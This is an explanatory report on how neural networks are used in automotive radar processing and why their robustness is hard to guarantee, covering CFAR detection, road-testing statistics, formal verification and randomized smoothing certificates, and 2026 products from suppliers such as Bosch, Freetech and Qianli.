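# Robustness and explainability requirements for neural networks in safety-critical automotive radar

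## What do neural networks do in a car's radar?

Automotive radar transmits radio waves, usually near 77 GHz, and uses their echoes to measure how far away objects are, in which direction they lie, and how fast they are approaching or receding. Mass-produced cars have used it for years for automatic emergency braking, collision warning and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front. It works in the dark and copes with fog and rain better than a camera or a lidar, which scans with laser light. Engineers used to write every step of the processing by hand, but they are now replacing some steps with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to example data.

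Emergency braking activates without the driver's approval, so a manufacturer has to know in advance how a radar network that can trigger it will behave. Robustness is the degree to which a network keeps its required performance when its inputs change in stated ways. A claim of robustness therefore has to specify both the performance and the change, for example that the network still finds 99 of 100 pedestrians within 50 m after the sensor has warmed by 40 degrees. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out what a network's output depended on. It helps an engineer trace unnecessary braking to a particular radar echo. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which a driving function is meant to work. It limits how many input changes the manufacturer has to account for.

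### From the chirp to the range-Doppler map

Nearly all car radars are frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radars, which transmit chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily. *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard processing chain. The receiver first mixes (multiplies) the echo with the signal being transmitted at that moment. The transmitted frequency has risen while the echo was travelling, so the two frequencies differ. A filter keeps only the difference, called the beat frequency, which increases with the object's distance. The beat frequency is in megahertz rather than gigahertz, which makes it easier to sample.

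The simulated radar in Rock, Toth and colleagues (2019), in *Complex Signal Denoising and Interference Mitigation for Automotive Radar*, gives convenient numbers. Its chirp climbs 1 GHz in 48 microseconds, a slope *S* of about 20.8 MHz per microsecond. For an object at distance *r* = 50 m, the signal travels 100 m there and back, which takes a third of a microsecond. With *c* for the speed of light, the beat frequency is

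*f* = 2*Sr*/*c* ≈ 6.9 MHz.

The radar takes 1,024 samples during each chirp. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into the frequencies it contains, turns those samples into 1,024 distance cells. Two objects must be at least *c*/2*B* apart to fall into different cells, where *B* is the width of the sweep. A 1 GHz sweep gives cells of 15 cm, so the object at 50 m falls in about the 333rd cell, and the last cell is at about 153 m. A 200 MHz sweep would give cells of 75 cm.

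Measuring speed takes more than one chirp. An object that approaches at 10 m/s moves only half a millimetre between chirps, far too little to change its distance cell. But the wavelength is just 3.9 mm, and the round trip shortens by twice the movement, so the phase of the echo (its position within the wave cycle) shifts by almost 90 degrees. A second Fourier transform, across 128 chirps, measures this shift. If the chirps follow each other without a pause, the series lasts about 6 milliseconds, which is long enough to separate speeds that differ by 0.3 m/s. Phase repeats after a full cycle, so speeds above about 20 m/s wrap around, and a car that closes at 25 m/s would look like one that recedes at 16 m/s. Designers raise this limit by shortening the chirp.

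The two transforms together produce the range-Doppler map, a grid of signal strength by distance and radial speed (speed along the line of sight). Each cell also holds a phase, which differs between receiving antennas because the echo reaches them at slightly different times. A third transform, across the antennas, turns those differences into a direction.

Radar measures direction less precisely than distance. With *N* antennas half a wavelength apart, it can separate two objects straight ahead only if their directions differ by at least 2/*N* radians. For the eight antennas in the example, that is about 14 degrees, or 12 m at a distance of 50 m. At that distance, the radar can measure range to 15 cm but cannot tell apart two cars three lanes from each other by direction alone. Newer sensors combine several transmitters with several receivers, and each pair acts as one virtual antenna. Eight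 transmitters and eight receivers make 64 virtual antennas, which in a single row would reduce the 12 m to about 1.6 m. Sensors that also spread their antennas vertically can measure height, and are sold as 4D or imaging radars.

### From the map to the brake

Most cells in the map contain only noise. The usual way to find the others is a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector. For each cell, it averages the power in the surrounding cells, skipping a few guard cells next to the one being tested so that an object's own energy does not raise the average. It multiplies that average by a fixed factor to get a threshold, and marks the cell as an object if its power is higher. The threshold rises with the background power, which is meant to keep the false alarm rate steady. Zhou and colleagues note that designers of safety functions set the threshold low, at 10 dB or less, to miss few objects,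 and rely on later steps to remove the extra detections.

Roldan, Palffy and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* why this rule performs poorly on roads. Setting the number of guard cells requires assuming an object size, but road users vary in size. A car 4.5 m long can cover thirty 15 cm cells. Some of its energy then falls in the averaging cells and raises the threshold, which makes the car itself harder to detect. A truck can mask a pedestrian beside it in the same way. Apparent size also changes with distance, so a bus that fills many direction cells nearby fills only one far away.

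The marked cells become a point cloud, a list of points, each with a position, a radial speed and a strength. Bosch (2025) reports 2,000 points every 50 milliseconds for its seventh-generation radar, whereas the range-Doppler map in the example has 131,072 cells for each antenna. No later step can recover a weak echo that the detector left unmarked.

A clustering routine next groups neighbouring points into objects and discards groups with very few points. A tracker, commonly a Kalman filter, predicts where each object should be in the next measurement and corrects the prediction with the new data. This lets it keep tracking an object that goes undetected for a frame or two and drop detections that flicker. Fusion software then matches the tracks with the camera's detections. Finally, the braking function divides the distance to an object in the car's path by the closing speed to get the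 time to collision, which is five seconds for an object 50 m ahead closing at 10 m/s. The car brakes when that time falls below a limit and the evidence for the object is good enough.

### Where the networks enter

A network can take over almost any of these steps.

| Step | Takes in | Puts out | Replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference removal | A distance profile or range-Doppler map with disturbances | The same profile or map, cleaned | Rules that blank or filter disturbed samples |
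| Detection | The full grid of distance, direction and speed | A grid of occupied cells, then a point cloud | The CFAR detector |
| Classification | The points or map region of one object | A class, such as pedestrian or car, with a score | Hand-set limits on size, speed and echo strength |
| Box and heading | A point cloud, or the grid before detection | Position, length, width and heading of each object | Clustering and geometric fitting |
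| Fusion | Data from several radars, or from radar and camera | One list of objects, or a map of free space | Rules that match separate object lists |

The network that Rock and colleagues built belongs to the first row. It removes the noise and the bursts that other cars' radars cause, and it is small. The best version for range-Doppler maps has six layers and about 10,000 weights. The cleaned map goes on to an ordinary detector, which could turn any false peak into a ghost object, a detection where no object exists. Rock and colleagues therefore require that the network add no artefacts. When they trained the network only to make objects stand out from the background, it suppressed noise best but lost the phase, which is needed to work out an object's direction. An engineer therefore can't judge the network by the clarity of its maps alone.

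Roldan and colleagues replaced the CFAR detector with a neural network. They drove a car with a radar and a lidar through Delft and recorded 35 minutes of data, nearly 17,000 radar frames. The lidar showed which cells of space contained something, and the network learned to reproduce that pattern from the radar data alone, so nobody had to label objects by hand. They compared the radar and lidar point clouds by Chamfer distance, which averages how far each point in one cloud lies from the nearest point in the other. The network's clouds came 77 percent closer to the lidar's than those of conventional CFAR detectors, and 28 percent closer than those of adapted versions of earlier networks. The gain is large, but it comes from one city, and an average distance is a poor guide to whether the network misses a single pedestrian, which a safety engineer would still want to know.

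Radar provides limited information for classifying objects. Zhou and colleagues give typical echo strengths of 2 to 3 decibels (relative to a reflector of one square metre) for pedestrians and bicycles, 10 for cars and 20 for large vehicles. But an object's echo strength varies with its material and the viewing angle, so a fixed threshold between classes will often be wrong. A neural network can combine echo strength with the object's shape and the spread of speeds within it, such as that caused by a pedestrian's swinging legs.

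Heading is hard to estimate because the Doppler shift depends only on motion towards or away from the sensor. A car crossing straight ahead at a right angle has almost no such motion. The network has to infer the heading from the layout of the points or from several consecutive frames.

In radar-camera fusion, the main choice is how early to merge the data. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between merging raw inputs, regions of interest, intermediate features inside a network, and final decisions. Early merging keeps weak evidence that either sensor alone would have dropped, but it also makes faults harder to trace because there is no separate radar output for an engineer to compare with the camera's.

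### Three kinds of error

A mistake anywhere in this chain reaches the driving functions as a missed object, a ghost object, or a real object with a wrong property, such as its speed, position or class. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, gave well-known examples in 2021, when the company dropped radar from its Autopilot system. According to Zhou and colleagues, the radar lost track of a car ahead that braked hard, caused false slowing under bridges, and missed a vehicle parked at the side of a main road. They attribute all three failures to the hardware of conventional radars and expect high-resolution sensors to fix them. The three kinds of error can overlap. The radar detected a real bridge at the right distance, but because it could not measure height, the car reacted as it would to a ghost object in its lane.

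When the radar misses an object and no other sensor finds it, emergency braking does not act, and the driver is left to avoid the collision. Adaptive cruise control may speed up towards a slower car. Pre-crash restraint systems, which tighten seat belts or prepare airbags before contact, have to wait for the crash sensors. The effect depends heavily on how long the miss lasts. A tracker can bridge one lost frame of 50 milliseconds, but in a one-second miss at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car gets 10 m closer to the object.

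Ghost objects do the most harm in emergency braking, because a car that brakes hard when nothing is ahead risks a rear-end collision. In cruise control they may only slow the car for no apparent reason, and in the restraints only tighten a belt unnecessarily. Ryan Rummer, who leads driver-assistance engineering at Bosch in North America, argued in Driving Vision News' *Ryan Rummer, Engineering VP and Regional Business Unit Leader ADAS* (2026) that combining camera and radar will reduce false alarms in emergency braking and work better in very low light. These two benefits conflict. A car that brakes only when the camera confirms the radar will rarely brake for ghosts, but it will also fail to brake for a pedestrian at night whom only the radar detects.

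A test that only counts detections can easily miss errors in an object's measured direction, speed or distance. An error of 2 degrees in direction shifts the reported position of a car 50 m away by 1.7 m sideways, about half a lane. Cruise control may then follow a car in the next lane or stop following the one in front. If the radar reports a closing speed of 10 m/s instead of the true 15 m/s at 50 m, the braking function calculates five seconds to impact instead of 3.3 and brakes late. Restraints act in the last moments before contact, so they tolerate even less error in speed and distance.

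### What is on the market in late 2026

Suppliers' announcements mix parts in series production with prototypes and trade-fair demonstrations. The newest product with a neural network inside the sensor is a radar from Qianli Technology, a Chinese developer of driver-assistance systems whose driving subsidiary bought a radar maker in June 2026. According to 凤凰网's news report of 23 October, *千里科技扔下关键一子，让AI长进雷达里* (2026), the radar has a neural-network processor that performs 10 trillion operations per second, and the sensor itself processes the signal, analyses the point cloud, classifies objects and predicts their motion.

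The radar has three modes. In edge mode, it sends the objects it has detected to the car's central computer. In satellite mode, it sends the beat signal before any detection, and a larger model in the central computer merges it with data from other sensors. The third mode supports both. The choice of mode affects error investigations because in edge mode the central computer never receives the echoes that the sensor's network rejected.

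The trade site RFID世界网, in *原生AI，毫米波雷达第四个入场* (2026), called this the first series-production design to detect and classify within the radar. It expected Geely group cars to get the sensor first but named no model that has it. 凤凰网 listed stability on real roads and large-scale deployment among the things Qianli still has to prove. The claim to be first is also doubtful, because three months earlier RFID世界网's *350米探测、性能全面超国标！福瑞泰克8T8R 4D成像毫米波雷达量产落地* (2026) reported that Freetech, another Chinese supplier, had declared its FVR60 radar in series production on 27 July. Freetech says the FVR60 combines AI algorithms with on-sensor classification of vehicles and pedestrians, and it has orders for nearly a million units from two Chinese car brands. Of the products covered here, the FVR60 is the clearest case of series production with AI in the sensor, though this relies on the supplier's own declaration.

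Chengtech, also Chinese, uses the satellite design. Its technology chief, Zhou Ke, states in 新浪网's *承泰科技CTO周珂：AI雷达的时代已经到来* (2026) that the company delivers radars for central computing in volume. This shows that the sensors are shipping, but not how many carmakers process their data with a neural network. Zhou Ke also claims that learned processing makes radar several times more robust in bad weather, but gives no measurement to support this.

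Bosch has demonstrated several radar systems but given few production dates. In 2025 it let customers ride in cars where one network combined data from several radars and another merged radar with video at an early stage. At the CES trade fair in January 2026 it presented the Radar Gen 7 Premium for the first time, without a production date. According to Bosch's *CES 2026* (2026), this radar detects pallets and car tyres more than 200 m away. Rummer added that the Gen 7 radar can pass its raw spectrum to AI models outside the sensor, which allows the use of a neural network but does not provide one.

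Texas Instruments sells chips that other companies use to build radars. Texas Instruments (2026) announced the AWR2188, a transceiver with eight transmitters and eight receivers, and the TDA5 family of processors for AI in the car. Neither was in series production at the time. Auto Innovations reported preproduction quantities of the AWR2188 and expected the first TDA5 samples by the end of 2026. According to the data sheet, Texas Instruments' *AWR2188* (2025, revised September 2026), processing can take place in the sensor or in a central computer. Texas Instruments and Altos also demonstrated a front radar that connects two of the transceivers to an older processor. Texas Instruments' *AWR2188 single-chip imaging radar in 16x16 edge configuration with TDA4 processor* (2026) gives this radar's range as more than 300 m and its horizontal resolution as 1 degree.

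At the embedded world fair in 2026, Bosch and Texas Instruments jointly demonstrated a network that draws a bird's-eye view of a car's surroundings, according to Elektroniknet's *Wenn KI-Modelle und Hardware zusammenwachsen*. AEEmobility describes the work as fitting existing networks, such as BEVFormer, to car chips. BEVFormer was designed for camera images, so the demonstration is weak evidence about radar.

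ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *Valeo liefert Radarsensorik mit 50-facher Auflösung an US-Elektroautohersteller* (2026) reported in July that the French supplier Valeo is providing a US electric carmaker with high-resolution radar supported by deep learning. The radar is supposed to let the carmaker move from assisted driving to level 3 by software update. At level 3, the car drives itself under stated conditions, and the driver may look away until the car asks for help. This would raise the demands on the radar, because a driver who is looking away cannot make up for a missed object.

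## Why is the behaviour of a radar network hard to guarantee?

If a driver is allowed to look away from the road, the carmaker has to know in advance how often the radar will miss objects or report ghost objects. An engineer can work out part of the answer on paper for a CFAR detector, but no comparable calculation exists for a neural network that replaces it.

### The guarantee behind a CFAR threshold

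In the most common type, cell-averaging CFAR, the threshold is *a* times the average power of *N* surrounding reference cells. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) applies the standard formula for this multiplier to range-Doppler maps:

*a* = *N*(*P*^(−1/*N*) − 1)

Here *P* is the false alarm probability, the chance that a cell containing only noise exceeds the threshold. With 16 reference cells and a *P* of one in a million, *a* is about 21.9, so a cell has to be nearly 22 times (13.4 decibels) stronger than its surroundings.

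If the noise power in each cell is independent and follows an exponential distribution with the same mean μ, the power in the tested cell exceeds a threshold *T* with probability e^(−*T*/μ). But *T* is calculated from *N* noisy cells, so it varies too. Averaging over the possible values of those cells gives *P* = (1 + *a*/*N*)^(−*N*), which rearranges to the formula above. The mean μ cancels out, so the false alarm rate is the same for weak and strong backgrounds. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (2017) treats this as the defining property of a CFAR detector.

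An engineer can use such a number to predict about one false alarm in every eight maps of 131,072 cells, or 2.6 per second at 20 maps per second. Lowering the threshold to 10 decibels would raise the predicted rate to about 55 false alarms per map. The theory also gives the chance of detection if the engineer assumes how the object's echo power varies. If the power follows an exponential distribution, 81 percent of echoes that average 20 decibels above the noise will exceed the 13.4-decibel threshold, but only 15 percent of those that average 10 decibels will.

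All of this depends on assumptions about the noise that do not hold on roads. The mean power of clutter, the unwanted echoes from the road surface, guard rails and vegetation, varies from place to place. Suppose the tested cell lies just inside a hedge that reflects ten times as much power as the road beside it, and half of the reference cells lie on the road. The average is then too low, and the false alarm probability rises from one in a million to about 360 in a million. If the tested cell is instead on the road just beside the hedge, the hedge raises the threshold by a factor of 5.5, enough to hide a weak echo.

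Clutter can also produce high peaks more often than an exponential distribution predicts. If its power followed a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 0.5, which has a much longer tail, a threshold designed for one false alarm in a million would produce about 5 false alarms in 1,000, even with a perfect estimate of the mean. Neighbouring cells are rarely independent, because one large object spreads over many of them.

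Radar engineers have responded with variants of the rule. *The Finer Points* (2024) describes one that measures how uneven the power is on each side of the tested cell and uses the result to choose an averaging method. Another sorts the reference cells by power and uses a fixed rank instead of the mean, so a single strong neighbour has little effect. The detector in *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) discards samples above a cut-off, estimates the noise from the rest, and repeats the process with a better cut-off. These variants relax some assumptions but still need a model of the background.

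A CFAR detector's guarantee therefore applies only to idealised noise, not to real roads. Its advantage over a network is that its assumptions can be stated in one line. An engineer can record an empty road, compare the measured power with the assumed distribution, and calculate how far the false alarm rate will be off. Researchers in Graz who work on radar interference prefer model-based processing, where assumptions are similarly explicit. For a network, no known equation links the weights to the false alarm rate. An engineer could feed it simulated noise and count the false alarms, but the measured rate would hold only for the kinds of noise tested.

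### No complete description of a pedestrian

Safety engineering normally starts from a requirement and checks the product against it. "Detect every pedestrian within 50 m" is clear in words, but to prove that a network meets this requirement, engineers would have to express it in terms of the network's input. For the example radar with eight antennas, that input is just over a million complex numbers per frame. The pattern a pedestrian produces in those numbers depends on clothing, posture, walking speed, viewing angle, carried objects, and reflections from the road and parked cars. Nobody can list all these patterns or define the boundary between them and the patterns a signpost produces.

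*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2024) argues that the raw sensor values reaching a perception network can combine in practically infinite ways, so an operational design domain can only describe them coarsely, in human terms such as weather and road type. Its examples come mostly from cameras. The problem is arguably worse for radar, because almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, but a range-Doppler map is much harder to check by eye.

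In practice, the training data take the place of the missing specification. Roldan and colleagues trained their detector to reproduce lidar data from Delft, so those data defined the correct answers. If the detector reported a car that the radar picked up but the lidar could not, that would count as an error. Abrecht and colleagues add that two networks can reach the same score on the same data and still fail in completely different situations, because the data do not determine how a network behaves on other inputs.

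Some requirements can be written down exactly, especially later in the processing chain, where the inputs are few and have a plain meaning. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, checked a small network that chooses which car an adaptive cruise control should follow. Its inputs are the lane position and up to ten bounding boxes from a camera, so some of the ten slots may be empty. The network must never choose an empty slot, and their tool searches all permitted inputs for a case where it does. A similar check would suit a network that works on radar tracks. Such a check can rule out an absurd output, but it does not show that the network chooses the right car.

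Abrecht and colleagues collected 14 such safety concerns, which are properties of the network, its data or its surroundings that can cause failures. They follow the causal chain of ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers risks that arise when nothing in the system is broken. In that chain, a triggering condition activates a weakness in the network, the network produces a wrong output, and the car may then behave dangerously. The table lists their four groups of concerns, with a radar example added to each.

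| Source | Concerns | Possible case in radar |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Limits to specifying the operational design domain; incomplete coverage of it; change over time | A new type of electric scooter with an unfamiliar echo |
| Data | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; bias; mismatch between the recorded data and real use | Neighbouring frames of one drive appear in both training and test data |
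| Network | Side effects of design choices; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility | A pedestrian flickers in and out of detection although the echoes hardly change |
| Evaluation | Gaps between intention, specification and implementation; measures that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases | An average over all distances hides misses close to the car |

The list comes from discussions among safety experts. It does not rank the concerns by how often they cause failures. It leaves out remedies because one remedy may address several concerns and its value depends on the car.

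### How much driving would be enough?

A carmaker without a full specification can still test the system on the road and count failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failures in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*), which drops to 5 percent when λ*n* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or almost three and a half years for a thousand test cars driving day and night.

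The target of 10⁻⁷ is illustrative, since the actual figure for a given radar depends on the relevant standards and law and on how much the car relies on that sensor. But any target of this order requires millions of hours of testing. A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 30 million to about 47 million hours. If the developers then retrain the network to fix the fault, the hours driven with the old weights no longer count directly, because the new network may fail elsewhere. For comparison, the 35 minutes of driving that Roldan and colleagues recorded would support only a claim of fewer than about five failures per hour, even if a network completed them without a failure.

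The right unit for measuring failures also depends on the function. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes failures per hour, for systems that run continuously, from the probability of failure on demand, for systems that respond to discrete events. Emergency braking needs both, because the system can brake unnecessarily at any time but can miss an emergency only when a collision threatens. To show that it misses fewer than one emergency in 10,000, a test team would need about 30,000 emergencies without a miss, and very few occur in ordinary driving.

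Consecutive radar frames show mostly the same objects from nearly the same angle, so they do not count as independent tests. At 20 frames per second, one hour contains 72,000 frames. If they were independent, an hour without a miss would support a claim that the miss probability is below 1 in 24,000 per frame. But if the scene takes ten seconds to change, the hour contains only 360 separate scenes, and the engineer can claim no more than a failure in fewer than 1 in 120 scenes. Abrecht and colleagues describe a related mistake in which almost identical frames from one recording enter both the training and the test data. The network then scores well on test scenes that are nearly the same as those it was trained on.

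The rule also assumes that test driving resembles later use. Thirty million hours on dry motorways would be weak evidence of safety in a city in heavy snow. Even a representative sample contains few of the rarest situations, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that there may be so many kinds of rare event that together they cannot be ignored. Some errors are also more serious than others. In *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) propose weighting each misclassification by its danger, with the heaviest penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for background.

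Engineers can make better use of test hours by choosing scenes deliberately. They can describe each scene by attributes such as weather, time of day and road curvature, and look for missing combinations. But 40 attributes with two values each give 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. The toolkit by Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg therefore requires only that every *pair* of values appear together at least once, which leaves 3,120 pairs to cover. In their example, with five attributes and 72 combinations, six photographs covered 8 percent of the combinations but 32 of the 57 pairs. A test set that covers every pair can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a wet road, a guard rail and a pedestrian beside a truck.

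Software engineers also measure the completeness of testing by whether the tests have exercised every branch of the program. This measure does not carry over well to neural networks, because a layer of 256 neurons, each either active or inactive, has 2²⁵⁶ possible activation patterns. Testers could instead require only that each neuron be activated once, but Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues point out that a single neuron usually has little connection with the final output.

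### What a robustness certificate proves

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that covers infinitely many inputs at once. The usual property is local robustness. A network *f* is locally robust at an input *x*, with radius ε, if

*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. It may be the largest change in any single value (the L∞ norm) or the square root of the summed squares (the L2 norm). A robustness certificate is a proof that the property holds for one recorded input. It guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, so it can be valid even when that answer is wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that no useful classifier can be robust everywhere, so some inputs cannot have a certificate. There must be a boundary between the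 inputs the classifier labels as pedestrians and those it labels as empty road, and close to that boundary a tiny change alters the answer.

Exact verification of a neural network is NP-hard, as *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) explains, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst case. Most tools therefore calculate a range that certainly contains all possible outputs but may be too wide. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives each input value a lower and an upper limit and carries these limits through the network layer by layer. If the lower limit on the correct answer's score is above the upper limit on every other answer's score, the network is proven to choose the correct answer for all inputs within the limits. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses this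 method for a network that helps a radio avoid jamming.

The range becomes too wide because interval arithmetic treats neurons separately. Suppose a signal strength *x* lies between 4 and 6, one neuron outputs *x*, another outputs *x* − 1, and the network reports an object when the first output minus the second is positive. The difference is always 1, so the network always reports an object. But interval arithmetic gives the first neuron a range of 4 to 6 and the second a range of 3 to 5, which yields a range of −1 to 3 for the difference, and the proof fails. The extra width builds up over many layers. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* reports that for normally trained networks, tools can verify only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail.

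Better tools track how each neuron depends on the input, so the two *x* terms in the example cancel. If the range is still too wide, they split the problem into cases, such as a neuron being active or inactive, and prove each case separately. This strategy, called branch and bound, gives tighter ranges but may produce an enormous number of cases.

Randomized smoothing works without looking inside the network. The user adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on every copy, and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability *p*, then no change with an L2 norm below

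*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies this result to medical images. The certificate belongs to the majority vote, so the car would have to run the vote as well. It is also statistical, because the user can only estimate *p*. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the certified radius at 99.9 percent confidence is about 2.5σ, and 100,000 copies raise it only to 3.8σ. At 20 frames per second, even the smaller number means 20,000 network runs every second.

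Another method, which needs less computation, is to design the network so that its output changes by at most a known amount, called the Lipschitz constant, for each unit of change in its input. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that a single run of the network then provides the certificate, if the best answer leads by a wide enough margin. The drawback is that training has only a fixed total margin to distribute among the examples. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) adds that bounds of this type tend to be loose.

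### Small changes in the numbers and on the road

All these certificates depend on a norm, and for radar the norm is a poor measure of physical change. If an object's echo has amplitude *A* in one cell of a complex-valued map, erasing the object changes the input by *A* in the L2 norm. Moving the object a quarter of a wavelength further away, about 1 mm, lengthens the round trip by half a wavelength and reverses the sign of the echo, which changes the input by 2*A*. A certificate wide enough to cover that movement would therefore also cover the object's disappearance, so the network would have to give the same answer whether or not the object was there.

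A network that receives only signal strengths, without phase, avoids this problem. But if the object moves into the next distance cell, 15 cm away, one cell empties and another fills. The total change is about 1.4*A*, which is again larger than the change from erasing the object. Real echoes spread over two or three cells, so the object may have to move 30 cm before this happens, which takes a pedestrian a fraction of a second.

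The norm fits added noise and weak stray echoes better, though the certified amounts are small. With 1,000 noisy copies, randomized smoothing can cover an extra echo in one cell with about three times the power of the smoothing noise, or 5 decibels above it. A CFAR detector with the 13.4-decibel threshold would not mark an echo that weak. Stronger smoothing noise would extend the certificate, but *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026), which uses the method for an optical gas sensor, notes that more noise generally reduces accuracy. In radar, it would reduce range. Smoothing noise ten times as strong as the receiver's own raises the total noise elevenfold, and because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, a given object would stand out only up to about 55 percent of the original distance.

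Ordinary Gaussian smoothing also treats all directions of change alike. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions that allow larger changes in some directions than in others. An engineer could use them to allow more change in the directions in which the sensor varies, but would first have to identify those directions.

An energy limit has a direct physical meaning in one case, when a hostile transmitter has limited power. The closest published work comes from radio communication. *A Method to Verify Neural Network Decoders Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses interval analysis to verify decoders against attacks within a stated power range. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) adapts smoothing to networks that recognise how a radio signal is modulated, and measures attacks by the ratio of signal energy to disturbance energy.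 The same kind of limit could describe a transmitter that disturbs a car's radar, but it would have to be high, because a direct signal travels only one way and can arrive much stronger than an echo.

For changes in the scene or the sensor, a more promising approach is to place a model of the change in front of the network and verify the two together. The verifier varies a few physical quantities, such as an object's distance, instead of a million separate cells. One benchmark does this with a generator that produces camera images of a car ahead from its distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings. For radar, a signal simulator could take the generator's place. The proof would then hold only for echoes that the simulator can produce, so someone would have to show that the simulator is realistic.

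### Which networks verifiers can handle

That benchmark is part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. None of the benchmarks they describe uses radar data.

| Benchmark | Network | What the verifier must prove |
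|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | About 13,000 parameters, five inputs | Ten stated properties of the turn advice |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers | Same class after changes of 1/255 in every pixel value |
| Camera movement indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million parameters | Same class after a movement of, for example, 0.01 mm |
| Object detector | YOLOv2 with a much smaller core, 52 × 52 pixel images | At least one box still finds the object |
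| VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters | Same class after changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

The largest figure is misleading, since some of the tasks for that network change only one pixel. The team that proposed the vision transformer and object detector benchmarks shrank those networks to make them easier to verify. The vision transformers classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly, far too few for any safety function. The tolerated camera movement is only 0.01 mm, which a car at 10 m/s covers in a millionth of a second. Within these limits, the tools achieve a good deal. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 tasks in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample, and the rules allowed at most six hours for each benchmark.

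A radar network can also be hard to verify even when it has few parameters. The denoising network by Rock and colleagues has only about 10,000 weights, fewer than the collision avoidance network, but it applies the same weights at every position in the map. If each of its five inner layers had eight channels, a full map of 131,072 cells would produce over five million neuron outputs, and the verifier would have to bound each one.

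Constraining networks may make it possible to certify larger ones. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) presents a Lipschitz-constrained version of DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. This task resembles radar detection, where the network labels every cell. However, the certificates still use a norm and so have its weaknesses.

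A proof about a network also has to hold for the arithmetic used in the car. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another, a problem they had not met in earlier competitions. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking counterexamples, the number of answers they scored as wrong or unsupported rose from 5 to 17 for the second-placed tool. Sensor processors often calculate with less precision than the computers that run verifiers, so a proof for the original network may not hold for the version in the car. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* addresses part of this problem by proving that the certifier's code is correct, including its rounding. The certifier handles networks in which every neuron connects to all neurons in the next layer, a design that would need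 far too many weights for a full radar map.

### Accepting a small share of failures

Probabilistic robustness asks for less. Zhao defines it as the probability that the network's answer stays the same when the input changes at random according to a stated distribution:

PR(*x*, γ) = Pr[*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)], with *x*′ drawn from within a distance γ of *x*.

A certificate requires that no change within the limit alters the network's answer, whereas a probabilistic guarantee allows a small share of changes to alter it. The probabilistic guarantee is often more useful for a sensor subject to accidental disturbances, because a disturbance that requires a million cells to change in a coordinated way will practically never occur by accident.

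An engineer can estimate this probability for a network of any size by sampling, and the 3/*n* rule applies again. If 30,000 random changes leave the answer unchanged, the share that would alter it is below 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. Simulating disturbances costs far less than testing on the road. For much rarer failures, some methods approach the failing region in stages, so they can estimate a probability of one in a million as the product of six probabilities of one in ten. The changes can also be physical. Two studies in Zhao's review use rotated or shifted images instead of adding noise to each pixel, and a radar engineer could similarly vary the antenna's gain or the position of a guard rail. However, almost all the work so far concerns image classification, and Zhao found no common benchmark for comparing the estimates.

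The weaker guarantee does not protect against a deliberate attacker, who will look for the rare changes that random sampling misses. It also depends on the chosen distribution of disturbances. A network may keep its answer under 99.99 percent of simulated disturbances and fail much more often in a car whose disturbances follow a different distribution. The guarantee still covers only one input. Zhao describes how to average it over all inputs, but that requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs on the road, which raises the same difficulties of specification and representative testing.

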